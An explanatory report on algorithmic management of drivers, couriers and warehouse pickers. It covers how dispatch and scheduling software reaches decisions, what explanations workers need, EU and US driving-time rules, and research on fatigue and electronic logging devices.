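# Explanations Owed to Workers Under Algorithmic Scheduling and Dispatch

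## Work assigned by software and the reasons workers ask for

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, wholly or in part. Researchers first applied the term to ride-hailing and delivery apps, but it now also covers ordinary employers. Examples include a haulage company whose software picks the driver for each load and a warehouse that calculates items per hour from its handheld scanners. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has surveyed employers on the subject. It counts even tools that only collect data about workers, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. Laws written for AI, such as the EU's AI Act, therefore cover only some of these tools.

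Scheduling allocates shifts, start times and working hours before the work begins. Dispatch comes later and assigns a particular load, order or trip to a particular worker. In either case, the software may decide alone or suggest a choice to a manager. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), most current applications assist managers rather than replace them, though work often still intensifies. The manager's involvement complicates any request for reasons, because if a manager picks the second name on a ranked list, the choice reflects both the ranking and the manager's judgement.

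### Three workers

This section uses three invented workers as examples: an employed long-haul driver, a self-employed courier and an agency warehouse picker. The details vary between companies.

The driver earns a wage from a haulage company. Its dispatch program matches loads to trucks by location, delivery deadline and the legal driving time each driver has left, which a device in the cab records (an electronic logging device in the United States, a tachograph in the EU). The program proposes the start time, the load and the route. If the driver is paid by the mile, it also determines most of the week's earnings. A manager still decides on dismissal, but may rely on the program's record of late arrivals or hard braking. A human dispatcher used to do all of this work by telephone, and a driver who thought a load unreasonable could argue with the dispatcher who had chosen it. A dispatcher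 may still answer the phone, but without knowing why the program chose that truck. The OECD found that 27 per cent of managers who use such tools reported trouble following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and dismiss workers, assign tasks and set pay. The app offers a courier an order at a stated fee, gives the customer an arrival time and collects a rating afterwards. Couriers can also face deactivation, the suspension or closing of their accounts. A restaurant manager or the controller of a courier firm used to hand out these jobs and decide whom to call again. Customers can now also watch the delivery on a map. For *When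 Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms. Customers tended to read a dot that stopped moving as laziness, when the cause might be a slow kitchen or a second order in the same bag. Couriers knew this, and some changed how they moved so that they would look right on the map.

The picker works for a staffing agency in another company's warehouse. A scanner shows the next item and its shelf, which effectively sets the route through the aisles. The time between scans gives the picker's work rate, or output per hour, which the warehouse compares with a fixed quota or with colleagues' rates. The warehouse uses a forecast of orders to decide how many agency staff to request, and the agency may use its own software to fill the shifts. Hourly pay is usually fixed, perhaps with a bonus tied to the work rate. The picker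 has no account to close, but the warehouse can ask the agency not to send a slow picker back. A shift supervisor used to give out the pick lists and judge who was slow, but now the warehouse and the agency may each have only part of the reason for a lost shift.

Couriers are much better documented than drivers or pickers. Most of what researchers know about algorithmic management comes from platforms, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, so findings about couriers often have to substitute for findings about the other two groups, whose employers, contracts and software are different.

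### How common it is

Estimates of the extent of algorithmic management range from a tenth of workers to nine-tenths of firms, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions. The OECD surveyed managers. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, surveyed workers and reported the results in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also surveyed workers, for *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025).

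| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | The firm provides at least one of 15 tools | United States 90%; France, Germany, Italy and Spain 79% on average; Japan 40% |
| Eurofound, 2024 survey | Employees in the EU | A computer program performs the function | Monitors performance 19%; allocates tasks 18%; determines working hours 10% |
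| Joint Research Centre, 2024–25 survey | Working-age people in all EU states | The allocation is automatic | Work schedules 24%; tasks 21% |

In the first row, a firm counts as an adopter whether one depot tracks its vans or software runs every shift, and the OECD attributes its high figures to this broad definition. The workers' answers are a better guide to how many people might have a decision to ask about. The figures for tasks are fairly consistent, at about one worker in five, but those for hours range from 10 to 24 per cent. That gap is probably due in part to wording, since a program that fills in a roster does not necessarily "determine" when someone works.

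Transport is above average on every measure. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which presents the first results of the same 2024 survey, reports that 18 per cent of transport workers said a program determined when they worked, the highest share of any sector. The Joint Research Centre also found that automated instructions and rosters were most common in transport. In the four European countries the OECD covered, 69 per cent of managers reported tools for instructing workers, but only 35 per cent reported tools for evaluating them. In the United States, both kinds were close to universal.

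Eurofound also reports that 26 per cent of workers said a program decided some elements of their work. Fifteen per cent of all workers said this and also said they had a clear procedure for raising a disagreement. About one worker in nine therefore has a program deciding part of the job and knows of no clear way to object.

Representative surveys put platform work at 2–5 per cent of EU employment, according to Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union*, a share similar to that of temporary agency work. With a little over 200 million people in work across the EU, that is roughly 4 to 10 million. Only about a fifth of the platform workers in the Joint Research Centre's survey had it as their main job. Simet and Bacciarelli write that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, but that number began as a forecast. The Council of the EU's *Five key questions about platform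 workers in the EU* gives 28.3 million for 2022 and forecasts 43 million for 2025. The survey range is more trustworthy than the forecast, and it means that most Europeans whose work a program allocates are conventional employees, like the driver.

### Notices, reasons and plausible reasons

A general notice describes how a system works, in the same words for everyone it affects. A delivery platform might tell its couriers that it offers orders according to distance from the restaurant, type of vehicle and recent record of accepting offers. An individual explanation gives the reasons for one decision about one worker, for example that an order went to someone else because that courier was 400 metres closer. A courier who has read an accurate notice may still not know which of the three factors lost them a particular order.

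An individual explanation can also be plausible but wrong. Suppose the picker loses a Thursday shift and the agency blames low demand. Orders were down that week, but if the program cut the shift by dropping the slowest tenth of pickers, a faithful explanation, one that names what actually produced the decision, would have to include the picker's work rate. Asking for a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change, can reveal the difference. In this case, it would tell the picker that ten more items an hour would have saved the shift, which the picker couldn't learn from "low demand."

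An explanation can rest on guesswork without anyone lying. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes drivers whose passengers wanted to know why software had chosen a certain route or order of drop-offs. The drivers had little access to the system's logic, but saying nothing could lead passengers to distrust them, so they pieced together an account from experience and available cues. Passengers heard the explanation but could not see the guesswork behind it. A dispatcher or agency supervisor whom a worker presses for reasons is in much the same position, and the answer matters even more to the worker than to a passenger.

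Many of the Indian app workers in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) believed that people ultimately decided their orders and pay and that the app only carried out the decisions; one suggestion was "a team in Bangalore". They had a point, since a program may choose the courier, but somebody at the company chose to count refused orders against couriers. A full explanation of a lost order might need both facts. Another worker in the study doubted that explanations would help, because workers would not understand the mathematics. This is a fair objection to publishing formulas but a weaker one to explanations in general, since most of the uses workers have for an explanation require no mathematics.

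### What an explanation is for

*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers in India, found that workers performed worst under moderate algorithmic control, where the system constrained them but was hard to understand and work with. It recommends performance measures in plain language, reasons workers can act on, notes whenever the rules change, and human review within a stated time. These remedies meet different needs, so an employer could provide one in full without meeting the other needs.

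Workers need to know the rules in advance to plan their week. A courier deciding whether to work on Friday evening wants to know how fees change with demand and whether turning down a distant order will mean fewer offers later. A general notice can cover this if it gives thresholds and the company announces changes before they take effect. The reasons for last Friday's decisions don't help much with planning if the rules have changed since.

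To correct a mistake, a worker needs the particular data, where they came from, and the rule that turned them into a decision. If a picker's scanner failed for twenty minutes, the record may show twenty minutes of idleness, and only someone who sees that entry can dispute it. A driver marked late at a depot needs the recorded arrival time to check it against the queue at the gate. Such mistakes are not rare. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. Clearing one's name also requires human review, meaning examination by a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Without it, a worker may understand an error exactly and still lack contestability, the practical ability to get a wrong decision reversed or compensated.

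When work is dangerous, the timing of an explanation matters more than its detail, because even a complete explanation can't protect a worker after the job is done. A driver offered a load late in the day has to know, before accepting, how much driving time and rest the plan assumes and what the consequences of refusing will be. Simet and Bacciarelli report that platform drivers in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries described taking rides they thought unsafe because they feared that refusing would hurt their ratings and might lead to the loss of their accounts.

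Discrimination is harder to expose, because an accurate explanation of one worker's case can conceal it. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even when the reason was illness or a strike. A rider who asked why they were getting fewer good shifts could have been told, correctly, that they had missed booked sessions. The rule was unlawful because it ignored the reasons for absence. To show that, a rider needs the rule itself and usually some evidence of how it affects different groups, and one worker's file seldom contains either.

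Bargaining also concerns the whole workforce, but it is about future conditions. A union negotiating over a warehouse system wants to know what the software is set to maximise, which settings management can alter, and how altering them affects workloads and injuries. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers' representatives should know which systems are in use, what data and criteria shape the important decisions, and how those systems affect working conditions. They add that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed. Piecing this information together from individual explanations would be slow and unreliable, however many a union collected.

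### Why employment status matters

What a worker can demand depends partly on whether the law treats them as an employee. Protection against unfair dismissal, a minimum wage and limits on working time generally belong to employees, and a courier whom the platform treats as an independent contractor may have none of them. Simet and Bacciarelli report the European Commission's estimate that one in five platform workers is misclassified as self-employed.

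On explanations, though, the courier can be better protected than the driver, which reverses the usual order. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, includes rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano point out that these safeguards apply only to platform work. The driver, with a permanent contract and perhaps a union, is not covered even if the haulage company's software works much like the courier's app.

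The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, still protects the driver, because it covers personal data whatever the worker's status and adds safeguards for certain automated decisions. But Aloisi and De Stefano object that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The agency picker also has to work out whom to ask. The agency employs the picker and ended the shift, but the warehouse owns the scanner data and set the rate, possibly with software from a third company. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible for systems they buy from outside vendors. That would help the driver more than the picker, whose employer may never have seen the software that measured the work.

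## How a dispatch or scheduling system reaches a decision

Dispatch programs took over from people in stages. At Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform with more than 60 million orders a day, experienced dispatchers first assigned the orders. The company then introduced a program that assigned orders one at a time, and later one that assigned them in batches for each district. Since 2019 it has matched orders to couriers across a whole city at once, as Liang, Luo and colleagues recount in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (2024). Glovo's *Hi, this is Jarvis* describes a similar start at the Spanish delivery company, where the algorithm first helped staff who assigned orders by hand.

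A citywide dispatch program compares all the new orders with all the couriers within reach, whereas a human dispatcher considered a few couriers for one order. The orders a courier receives from the program therefore depend on where the other couriers are.

### Data, filters and predictions

Meituan's program runs every 30 seconds in each city. It starts from a snapshot of the new orders, the available couriers' positions and the orders they are already carrying. It has less than ten seconds to finish because the couriers keep moving. Glovo's *Privacy Statement for Riders* for Italy lists the data used to make an offer as location, vehicle type, estimated delivery time, and the order's volume and weight.

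Filters then remove the pairings that the company rules out. At DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, the filters cover pickup distance, service range and other business rules, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *GenMatch* (2026). Wolt, a Finnish delivery company, puts availability first in its *Algorithmic Transparency*, which means that a courier must be online and ready to accept deliveries. DoorDash, a US delivery platform, has kept assignment rules in configuration files, which its dispatch program reads at each run. Other filters only save computing time. Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, leaves out some pairs of riders and drivers to keep the calculation manageable, according to Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023). If a filter removes a worker, that worker gets no score for the order, so a better record would not have helped them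 get it.

For each remaining pair, the program predicts what would happen if that worker took the order. Weinstein (2021), in *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash’s Dispatch Problem*, describes separate estimates of when the food will be ready, how long the courier will need to travel, park and collect it, and how likely the courier is to accept. Some of these come from machine learning, but the estimate for parking can simply be the average time couriers took at that store over the past month. *Batching and Matching for Food Delivery in Dynamic Road Networks* (2020) combines the main times as follows:

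$$\text{delivery time} = \max(\text{assignment} + \text{travel to restaurant},\ \text{preparation}) + \text{travel to customer}$$

The formula takes a maximum because the courier travels while the kitchen cooks. Suppose assignment takes 1 minute, the kitchen needs 15 and the trip to the customer takes 10. A courier 4 minutes from the restaurant and another 9 minutes away would both deliver in 25 minutes, so the nearer one has no advantage. If the kitchen in fact needed only 5 minutes, the nearer courier would have delivered in 15 minutes and the other in 20. A courier can therefore lose an order because of a wrong estimate of the kitchen's preparation time, even when every record about the courier is correct.

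### Scores

The program next turns its predictions into a single number for each pair. At Meituan this combines several goals, including how late the order would be and how much distance it would add to the courier's route. The weights on these goals change during the day. The program compares recent results with a target drawn from past performance, and gives more weight to a goal that is falling behind:

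$$\text{new weight} = \gamma \times \text{shortfall} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{old weight}$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the weight changes. If γ is 0.2 and the old weight is 0.5, a shortfall of 1 raises the weight to 0.6, while meeting the target lowers it to 0.4. Meituan's staff can also raise the target for a goal they consider more important. Every half hour, the program revises how much weight it gives to the worst likely outcomes, and it tends to give them more at lunchtime and in extreme weather. A courier could therefore be assigned an order at 11:30 and, in the same place at noon, be passed over for an identical one.

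Lyft's score measures how much a trip would add to a driver's expected earnings, including later earnings, which depend on where the trip ends. Leaving out cancellations and a discount for later earnings, the score is the fare plus what the driver can expect to earn from the destination onwards, minus what the driver could expect by staying put. Azagirre and colleagues use the example of a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. who can expect to earn $225 over the following hours. A $30 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver could then expect $180, would score minus $15. A $20 trip to an airport, where the driver could then expect $230, would score $25 despite the lower fare.

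These expectations describe an average driver at that place and time, so a low score may have nothing to do with what the driver did. Lyft's team chose not to estimate the expectations with deep learning, which they considered not transparent enough for such a critical system.

### Matching workers to orders

Picking the best worker for each order separately would not work, because two orders may have the same best worker. The program has to solve what mathematicians call the assignment problem. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of giving order $j$ to worker $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the worker gets the order and 0 otherwise. The task is to

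$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every order } j, \qquad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every worker } i.$$

Under the first condition, each order goes to exactly one worker, and under the second, each worker gets at most one order. Lyft uses the same structure but maximises the total score instead of minimising it, and it can leave a request waiting.

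Take three couriers and three orders, with the minutes each courier needs to reach each restaurant as the cost:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Courier B | 6 | 15 | 11 |
| Courier C | 9 | 14 | 7 |

There are six ways to share out the orders, with totals of 18, 25, 26, 29, 32 and 36 minutes. The best gives order 2 to A, order 1 to B and order 3 to C, for 5 + 6 + 7 = 18. Courier A is the nearest to order 1 but does not get it, because the total would then be at least 26 minutes, with B on order 2 and C on order 3.

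The middle column shows the reason. A can reach order 2 in 5 minutes, while B and C would need about three times as long. B is a good substitute for A on order 1, being only two minutes further away. A's own record and distance to order 1 would not reveal this, so a counterfactual explanation would need to include the other couriers.

Timing can produce the same result. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, a rider requests a trip at 6:00 p.m., when driver B is two minutes away and driver A is three. A minute later, a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending the nearest available driver to each rider in turn takes 12 minutes of pickup driving in total, while swapping the drivers takes 8. Lyft can avoid some of these inefficient early matches by gathering requests for a few seconds before assigning drivers. Driver B then loses the nearer trip because of a later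 request.

Sometimes a dispatch system has no reason to choose one worker over another. DoorDash used to assign orders to couriers with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching. It then moved to a mixed-integer program, a more flexible formulation that can give a courier several orders at once. Jin (2020), in *Next-Generation Optimization for Dasher Dispatch at DoorDash*, reports that the two methods agreed more than 99 per cent of the time and differed only where several solutions were equally good. In those cases, the choice of method determined which courier got the order, and any explanation based on the couriers themselves would have been false.

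Large dispatch systems may not find the best assignment of orders to couriers. Meituan's couriers can carry up to five orders each during the noon peak, and there are far too many combinations to check. Meituan's program breaks the task into a series of one-to-one matchings, guided by a model trained on high-quality solutions that the company computed offline. This produces good assignments quickly but does not guarantee the best ones.

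### From the match to the offer

Even after finding a match, DoorDash's program may hold an order until the food is nearly ready or a more suitable courier finishes another delivery. A courier waiting outside the restaurant may therefore receive no offer while the program holds the order for someone else. If a courier declines an offer, the program looks for another courier. The program's estimate of how likely each courier is to accept also influences who receives an offer, so couriers can lose orders they would have taken.

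Until recently, companies that used machine learning in dispatch mostly kept it out of the final matching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a DiDi system in which a trained model estimates the long-run value of each match while a conventional optimiser still makes the assignment. GenMatch, DiDi's newer system, uses one trained model for prediction, scoring and matching, and leaves only the earlier filters in place. It picks the most promising pair of driver and order, removes every other pair that includes either of them, reassesses the remaining pairs and picks again. In 14-day live tests in three cities, it raised the trip completion rate by 3.86 per cent and drivers' income by 2.99 per cent compared with DiDi's existing system.

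Part of the score for each pairing of a driver with a trip changes after every pick, which makes decisions harder to explain. When Liu and colleagues froze the first-round scores and used them in a standard matching method, the completion rate in a simulation of one city fell by 3.07 per cent. A list of drivers' initial scores would therefore not reliably show why one of them got a trip.

### Shifts in order of score

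Scheduling happens before there are any orders, so the program has no distances to compare. Some platforms instead release a limited number of shifts and let couriers choose in order of score. For example, in the Deliveroo system that the Bologna court ruled against in 2020, riders with higher scores for reliability and participation booked first, according to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*. Fava (2021), in *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*, gives the three weekly booking times as 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00.

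Suppose 40 riders want a Friday evening shift that has 30 places. If 30 of them book at 11:00, a rider whose low score delays booking until 15:00 will find none left. That result depends on the other riders' choices and the number of places as well as the score. On a quiet Tuesday, a rider with the same score might still have got a place.

Uber (2026) describes a current version for couriers in the Netherlands, who work for staffing agencies. Every Wednesday, couriers learn which group they are in, and the group determines when they can start booking on Friday. Uber lists four measures from the previous week:

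- the share of booked time the courier spent online
- the share of pickups and drop-offs that were on time
- the share of orders running past the end of a shift that the courier chose to complete
- the number of shifts the courier cancelled

A courier who books four hours and works three scores 75 per cent on the first measure, and waiting at a restaurant does not count as lateness. But Uber gives no weights or thresholds, and elsewhere in the same guide it leaves cancellations off the list. Couriers may refuse an order that would run past the end of their shift, but refusing lowers their result on the third measure and may mean they book later the following week.

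Other platforms use longer periods. *Batch System*, a guide for riders of the delivery platform foodora in Austria, attributes 60 per cent of the score to reliability and punctuality over four weeks. In Canada, SkipTheDishes' *Guide to Preferential scheduling and order assignment* describes a system that fills the weekly schedule from couriers' stated availability, favouring those whose delivery statistics over 28 days are better than those of other couriers in the same zone. SkipTheDishes leaves acceptance rates out of these statistics because its couriers are independent contractors who may refuse orders. But when it assigns orders, it considers how likely a courier is to reject them. The company does not explain how it estimates this, but if it uses past refusals, couriers who refuse orders can still be offered fewer later.

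Even an accurate score may not explain a lost shift. Glovo's riders in Italy used to book shifts in an order set by length of service, availability at peak times, reviews and efficiency, according to Reuters' *Digital wild west* (2022). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also found that Glovo scored riders to set their booking priority, and AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* describes a further score that was hidden from couriers. In Rieti, a rider whom Reuters calls Marco climbed the ranking and then suddenly could not book any hours. Riders and unions blamed bots that other couriers paid for, which booked hours as soon as they appeared, whatever the courier's rank. Glovo's Italian riders can now log in whenever they like, but they still compete for orders.

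### Truck loads and remaining hours

A haulage company can use the same assignment formula, with loads in place of orders. The main difference is the legal limit on driving time, which works as a constraint. A short empty drive to the pickup can make up for a late delivery in the total cost, but nothing can make up for breaking a constraint. If $t_{ij}$ is the driving time that driver $i$ would need to reach and deliver load $j$, and $H_i$ is the legal driving time the driver has left, the program adds the rule

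$$x_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } t_{ij} > H_i.$$

Suppose a load needs five hours of driving from pickup to delivery. One driver is half an hour from the pickup and has five hours of driving time left. Another is two hours away and has nine hours left. The nearer driver would need five and a half hours, so is ineligible. The system assigns the load to the second driver, who needs seven hours, despite the longer empty drive to the pickup.

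The limit is fixed, but the driving time is a prediction. If the predicted time for the loaded trip were four hours and twenty minutes, the nearer driver would qualify with ten minutes to spare. The explanation "You did not have enough hours" may therefore depend on a traffic forecast. A program that plans several days ahead can also pass over an eligible driver to save their hours for a longer load the next day.

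Adding delivery windows, truck capacity and several stops turns the task into what researchers call the vehicle routing problem. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *RouteExplainer* that people who know exactly how a conventional routing program works may still struggle to explain a particular route, because the optimisation behind it is too complicated to summarise.

### Warehouse rates set by comparison

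A warehouse program needs only a threshold, not matching, to judge a picker's work rate. If the quota is fixed at 95 items an hour, a picker who scans 98 meets it regardless of what anyone else does.

Suppose a warehouse's program flags any picker whose scan rate is below 90 per cent of the team's median. Five pickers scan 92, 98, 104, 110 and 121 items an hour. The median is 104, so the threshold is 93.6, and the program flags only the slowest picker. If the agency replaces that picker with one who scans 115, the median rises to 110 and the threshold to 99. The program then flags the picker who scans 98, even though that picker's work has not changed.

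The explanation "Your rate was below the threshold" would be true in both weeks for the picker the program flagged, but in the second week it would omit that the threshold had moved, and why. The picker also couldn't have known in advance what rate would be enough, since that depended on colleagues' work that week.

### The kinds of reason behind a decision

These decisions can have five kinds of reasons, and a single decision often combines several. A hard rule is the easiest to state, for example that the driver lacked the hours or the courier was outside the zone. The worker can check the rule against the record, unless the rule applies to a predicted figure.

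A worker's own score is also fairly easy to explain if the company gives the underlying data and weights. Of the reasons for a decision, it is the one workers can do the most about, by correcting an entry or changing how they work. But the effect of a score depends on other factors, such as the number of shifts available, and a courier who improves may gain nothing if everyone in the zone improves too.

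The company chooses the objective its system pursues. Wolt states that its algorithm generally tries to minimise the total kilometres and time for all deliveries together. In the three-courier example, courier A would get order 1 only if the company valued a minute on that order more than five minutes on the others. The assignment contains no error for A to correct, so A can only argue that the company should value something else.

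Predictions are harder to challenge because a worker who loses work to one rarely finds out whether it was right. If a program passes over a courier because it predicts a refusal, the courier never gets the chance to accept. The company could check its predictions across thousands of offers, but a courier sees only the offers they receive.

Reasons that depend on other workers' situations are the hardest to see from one worker's file. Courier A lost order 1 because B could cover it and nobody else was near order 2, and the picker fell below the threshold because a faster colleague joined the team. To explain either decision accurately, the company would have to tell the worker something about other people, even without naming them.

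## Dispatch, driving limits and fatigue on the road

A truck dispatch program can assign only loads that fit within the driver's remaining legal hours, which it gets from the log in the cab. The log does not record how well the driver slept, so an exhausted driver with hours left counts as available.

### The limits in the United States and the EU

The US column below follows the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking. The EU column follows Regulation 561/2006. Both columns cover a driver working alone with a goods vehicle.

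| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a day | 11 hours | 9 hours, or 10 hours twice a week |
| Break | 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving |
| Length of the working day | No driving after the 14th hour since coming on duty | 13 hours, or 15 hours up to three times between weekly rests |
| Daily rest | 10 hours | 11 hours, or 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests |
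| Longer periods | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 | 56 hours of driving in a week and 90 in any two weeks |

The EU's 13 and 15 hours follow from the rest rule, because the driver has to fit the daily rest into each 24-hour period. In the United States, the 14 hours run continuously, so a two-hour lunch off duty does not extend them. A driver who meets unexpected snow or a closed road may get up to two more hours, but a delay at a loading dock does not qualify.

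FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) made the US half-hour break due after eight hours of driving instead of eight hours on duty. Any half-hour without driving counts, even if the driver spends it loading. The same revision widened the short-haul exception. Drivers who stay within 150 air miles of their base (about 173 ordinary miles) and return within 14 hours do not have to keep the detailed log.

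The main limits stayed the same in 2025 and 2026, but on 1 July 2026 the EU extended its rules from goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes to include vans over 2.5 tonnes in international haulage. Union contracts can add limits, such as the overtime rules at the US parcel company UPS.

### Why legal hours are a poor measure of fatigue

Suppose a US driver starts at 06:00 on Monday, drives the full 11 hours with a half-hour break, and takes exactly 10 hours off. The next shift can legally start at 03:30 on Tuesday, and the one after that at 01:00 on Wednesday. By Wednesday, the driver is working through the hours before dawn, when the body clock makes people sleepiest, and has had to sleep in the late afternoon and evening.

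Drivers have to fit meals, washing and everything else into their ten hours off duty, as well as sleep. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. By the end, those allowed six hours or less performed as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. A driver's statement that they feel fine is therefore weak evidence that they are fit to drive, and so is a log with plenty of hours left.

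Three hours waiting at a dock use up none of a driver's 11 driving hours, so by that measure the driver is no more tired than on arrival. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025) cites research from 2011 in which safety-critical events, such as near-crashes, became modestly more frequent as working and driving hours accumulated, and breaks from driving reduced the risk. A wait presumably works better as a break if the driver can sleep than if the driver has to keep moving up a queue.

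### A slow loading dock

A driver comes on duty at 06:00 and drives for an hour to a shipper. After loading, the trip to the customer needs 9.5 hours of driving and a 30-minute break. If loading takes $L$ hours, the driver arrives at

$$06{:}00 + 1 + L + 9.5 + 0.5 = 17{:}00 + L.$$

| | One hour of loading | Four hours of loading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shipper | 08:00 | 11:00 |
| Reaches the customer | 18:00 | 21:00 |
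| Total driving | 10.5 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Time since coming on duty | 12 hours | 15 hours |

The window closes at 20:00, so the second trip is illegal, even though the driver has half an hour of driving time to spare. A dispatch program that compared only driving time with the 11-hour limit would accept both trips. It also needs to check that driving, loading and breaks together fit into what remains of the 14 hours. (In the EU, neither trip would be legal, because 10.5 hours of driving is too much for any day.)

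The plan fails if loading takes more than three hours. Whether that looks like enough time depends on how the program estimates loading time. Suppose the last ten trucks at this shipper took one hour eight times and four hours twice. The average is 1.6 hours, which gives an arrival at 18:36 and a comfortable margin. But if the pattern continues, one trip in five will run past the window, and a driver who sees only the planned arrival time cannot know this.

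To judge the load before accepting it, the driver would need to see:

- the loading time in the plan, and how often this shipper has exceeded it
- the driving time and the average speed behind it
- when and where the plan places the break
- the latest time the truck can leave the dock, in this case 10:00
- where the truck can park if it leaves later than that, and whether the late delivery would count against the driver

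From the fourth item, the driver learns in advance that the run cannot legally finish that night if loading ends after 10:00. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, and it fits on one line of a screen without disclosing anything about the program's formulas or other drivers.

How the time at the dock is logged can also determine whether the trip is legal. US drivers may split their daily rest into two periods totalling at least 10 hours, one of at least two hours and the other of at least seven hours in the truck's sleeping berth. When the two periods are used together, neither counts towards the 14 hours. If the driver was off duty for three of the four hours at the dock, and sleeps for seven hours in the berth after arriving, the 21:00 arrival becomes legal. But the entry has to be true, and a driver who was supervising the loading was on duty. A dispatcher who wants the load delivered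 has a reason to prefer "off duty", which would leave the driver with a shorter night's rest.

### Testing a longer day

FMCSA is preparing to test whether drivers can safely pause the 14-hour clock. Under its proposed Split Duty Period pilot, a driver could pause the window once a shift for between 30 minutes and three hours, including while on duty at a pickup or delivery point. In the example, a three-hour pause would move the end of the window from 20:00 to 23:00, so the driver could legally arrive at 21:00 after the same morning at the dock. That driver would be just as tired as one outside the pilot, who could not legally make the trip.

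FMCSA proposed a similar pause in 2019, limited to time off duty, and dropped it from the 2020 rule. Many commenters feared that trucking companies, shippers or receivers would press drivers to use it for purposes other than rest. A shipper, for instance, might be in less of a hurry to load a truck if the delay no longer used up the driver's legal hours. FMCSA says it will watch for such pressure during the pilot and record what kind of time drivers use for the pause.

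The study measures fatigue much more directly than a driving log does. Each driver works for one month under the current rules and three months with the pause, so the study compares the same people under both. They wear a wrist device that estimates sleep, rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and take a daily three-minute reaction test. FMCSA calculated that 175 drivers would give it a 95 per cent chance of detecting an average change of a quarter of a standard deviation, and chose 256 to detect smaller changes. That should be enough drivers to detect changes in reaction times, but it is far too few for crashes, since 256 drivers over three months add up to only 64 years of driving.

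A second pilot would let drivers split the 10-hour rest more flexibly, with as little as five consecutive hours in the berth. According to FMCSA (2026), nine drivers completed pre-tests for each pilot between April and July 2026, and the full programmes, with 256 drivers each, should start in 2027. The agency published its data-collection plans for both in October (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Rethinking the clock*).

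### What electronic logs changed

From December 2017, the United States required most long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device (ELD) in place of a paper log. The government expected this to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested the prediction with a comparison known as difference-in-differences:

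$$\text{effect} = (\text{small}_{\text{after}} - \text{small}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{large}_{\text{after}} - \text{large}_{\text{before}})$$

Many of the largest companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them. If crashes rose from 100 to 108 a month at small companies and fell from 100 to 98 at large ones, the estimated effect would be 10 extra crashes a month. This estimate is valid only if crashes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the mandate.

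The data came from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018, with eight large companies as the comparison group. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that single-truck companies had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26 per cent more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding or following too closely. The most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36 per cent at first and by more than half once strict enforcement began in April 2018, the researchers wrote in *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019).

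The crash results are less certain. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* gives increases of 11.6 per cent for independent owner-operators and 9 per cent for companies with two to 20 trucks. The published abstract is more cautious, reporting that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large ones and "may have increased". The abstract is the better one to rely on. US police record several hundred thousand crashes involving large trucks each year, so even the reduction in crashes that the government predicted would have been about 1 per cent or less, which is hard to detect in 20 months of data.

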